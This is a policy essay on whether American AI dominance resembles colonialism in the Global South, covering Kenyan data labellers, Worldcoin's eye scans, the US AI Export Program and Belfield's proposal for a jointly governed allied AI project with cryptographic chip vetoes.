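Some critics of American technology in the Global South think the problem is much deeper than an unreliable supplier. In "Digital Colonialism" (2019), Michael Kwet used the example of South Africa to argue that American companies control the software, hardware and networks that other countries depend on for their digital lives. He argued that this control lets the companies collect rent and data, lets American intelligence agencies spy, and shapes how people think technology has to work.

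In 2025 researchers at Oxford University found that only 32 countries had data centers specialized for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the centers that other organizations used for AI work. Abeba Birhane argued in "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa" (2020) that dependence on imported systems holds back local ones. She noted that Nigeria, one of Africa's more technologically advanced countries, imported 90% of its software, while its own programmers mostly made add-ons for foreign products.

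In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies collecting data now treat human life as a raw material that is there for the taking, as colonizers once treated land. They compare the terms of service that users accept without reading to the Requerimiento, a declaration of Spain's authority that conquistadors read out in Spanish to people who could not understand it.

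In July 2023 Worldcoin, a project that Sam Altman cofounded, offered Kenyans about $50 in cryptocurrency in exchange for eye scans. Thousands lined up. The scans were meant to help distinguish people from AI systems online, but many participants wanted the money and knew little about what would happen to their scans. Kenya's government suspended the scanning within days, and in May 2025 the High Court ordered the data deleted.

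### Data workers in Nairobi

AI companies also need people to label text and images. In January 2023 *Time* magazine described three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, between OpenAI and Sama, a San Francisco company that employed workers in Nairobi. About three dozen Kenyans labeled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT.

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. *Time* calculated that the workers took home $1.32 to $2 of that, or 11% to 16%. The most junior had a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Sama replied that workers could take home up to $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also paid for offices, managers and benefits.

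The four workers *Time* interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred. In February 2022 Sama canceled the work eight months early, after a related project for OpenAI involved images that were illegal in the United States. Most of the workers moved to other tasks that did not include the monthly bonus, and some lost their jobs.

The pay was terrible by American standards but close to a legal wage in Nairobi, and nobody forced people to take the job. Low pay alone doesn't make this colonialism. The case is better evidence that the workers had little control. Two American companies negotiated the price and the tasks, and Kenyans suffered most of the psychological harm of making a product safer for users around the world.

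Many of the rules that govern AI use abroad are made in the United States. A company in California decides what a model will refuse to discuss in Swahili, and officials in Washington decide who may buy the chips it runs on. Kenyans can vote out their own government, but that government has no formal say in either decision.

### Is "colonialism" the right word?

Colonial powers seized land, forced people to work for them and killed many who resisted. A data worker can quit, and Google has no army in South Africa. Couldry and Mejias accept that the violence is missing, but say the likeness lies in taking resources on a huge scale and treating this as natural. Calling this colonialism still makes it hard to distinguish a bad bargain from conquest. Bahrami (2025) argues that people under AI-driven domination often don't realize that they are oppressed. That may be true of some of them, but critics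 can also use this argument to dismiss anyone who says she is satisfied.

Many users gain from foreign technology. Britain's Vodafone helped to develop M-Pesa, a service that lets Kenyans send money by phone. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of poverty. American AI could do similar good by giving medical advice where doctors are scarce, and blocking it for the sake of independence would hurt people with few alternatives.

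Governments in poorer countries can also resist American technology companies. In 2016 India's telecommunications regulator banned Free Basics, Facebook's service offering free access to a limited selection of websites. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Facebook's parent company, Meta, in Kenyan courts, rejecting Meta's argument that those courts had no authority over it.

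China gives these governments another choice. The Korea Times reports that China has provided grants and loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul warns that American lectures about communism will not stop developing countries from choosing cheaper Chinese models, especially if Washington offers no alternative. But Chinese suppliers can create dependence too. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years, which China denied.

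These objections are strong against the claim that poorer countries are colonies now, but weaker against the fear of what a commanding American lead would bring. India could turn down Free Basics because Indians had other ways to get online. But if American models were years ahead of every alternative, a government that refused them could be denying its people much better medicine and schooling.

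### What Washington offers

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for AI to be democratized, especially for the Global South. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned that when a few control the algorithms and digital infrastructure, the result is domination. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI.

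Kratsios did bring an offer. At the summit he presented details of the American AI Export Program, which Atlantic Council describes as having three main parts:

- A "national champions" initiative would combine leading AI companies from partner countries with American technology.
- The World Bank and two American government lenders would help to finance purchases.
- A new tech corps within the Peace Corps, the US volunteer service, would help governments use AI in public services.

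These offers are useful and answer some of the critics. A Nigerian company that became a national champion could do more than write add-ons, and cheap loans could pay for data centers in countries that have none. But lenders expect repayment, and the program doesn't change the rules. None of its three parts gives buyers a vote on American export controls or a guarantee that Washington will keep supplying them.

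### Would a share in the decisions help?

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States develop the most advanced AI jointly with leading companies and allies, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and members of the EU. The allies would contribute chipmaking, talent and energy, and share the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield judges that such a project would be more legitimate, safer and harder to misuse than a private or purely American one, but also the least likely of the three to happen.

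A joint project would make secret decisions harder, because several governments would expect to know when a major training run was starting and what the test results were. Belfield thinks the project would also reassure adversaries, since a president could not easily persuade so many partners to join a surprise attack.

Yet he does not expect the allies to get a vote. Decisions by consensus could produce deadlock, and under majority rule the allies might outvote the United States. He thinks Washington would more likely make the decisions itself, with its partners "notified or consulted". They could still complain and, if that failed, leave, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit.

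The value of leaving would depend on what an ally could take with it. Belfield would put the computers in the United States, protected by its security agencies. An ally that had contributed only money could leave, but it couldn't take the finished model. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have more influence, because the project would keep needing new machines and chips from them. But Belfield acknowledges that the East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China, which would make it risky for them to withhold anything.

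His model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the cost and received different levels of access. Turkey, one of those allies, says it paid $1.4 billion. In 2019 Washington expelled it from the program for buying a Russian air defense system that might have exposed the plane's secrets. The security concern was serious, but Turkey had no vote on its expulsion and never received its planes.

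Belfield describes a stronger safeguard in his separate proposal for an agreement on chips. Engineers could design AI chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. If the allied project used such chips, each partner would have a veto that did not depend on a president's goodwill. The veto would cover training but not what Washington did with the model afterward, so allies would need a similar lock on the most dangerous uses. They would also need to know that the United States was not training another model elsewhere.

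A real veto might improve the poll numbers, but its main advantage is that it would work even under a president allies distrusted. The United States would have to give up some control to grant one, and it did not let Britain keep a similar right over the atomic bomb. A veto for allies would also do little for the Global South, because none of the countries Belfield lists is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. More governments would share in the decisions, but people in Nairobi would still have to live with decisions made elsewhere.
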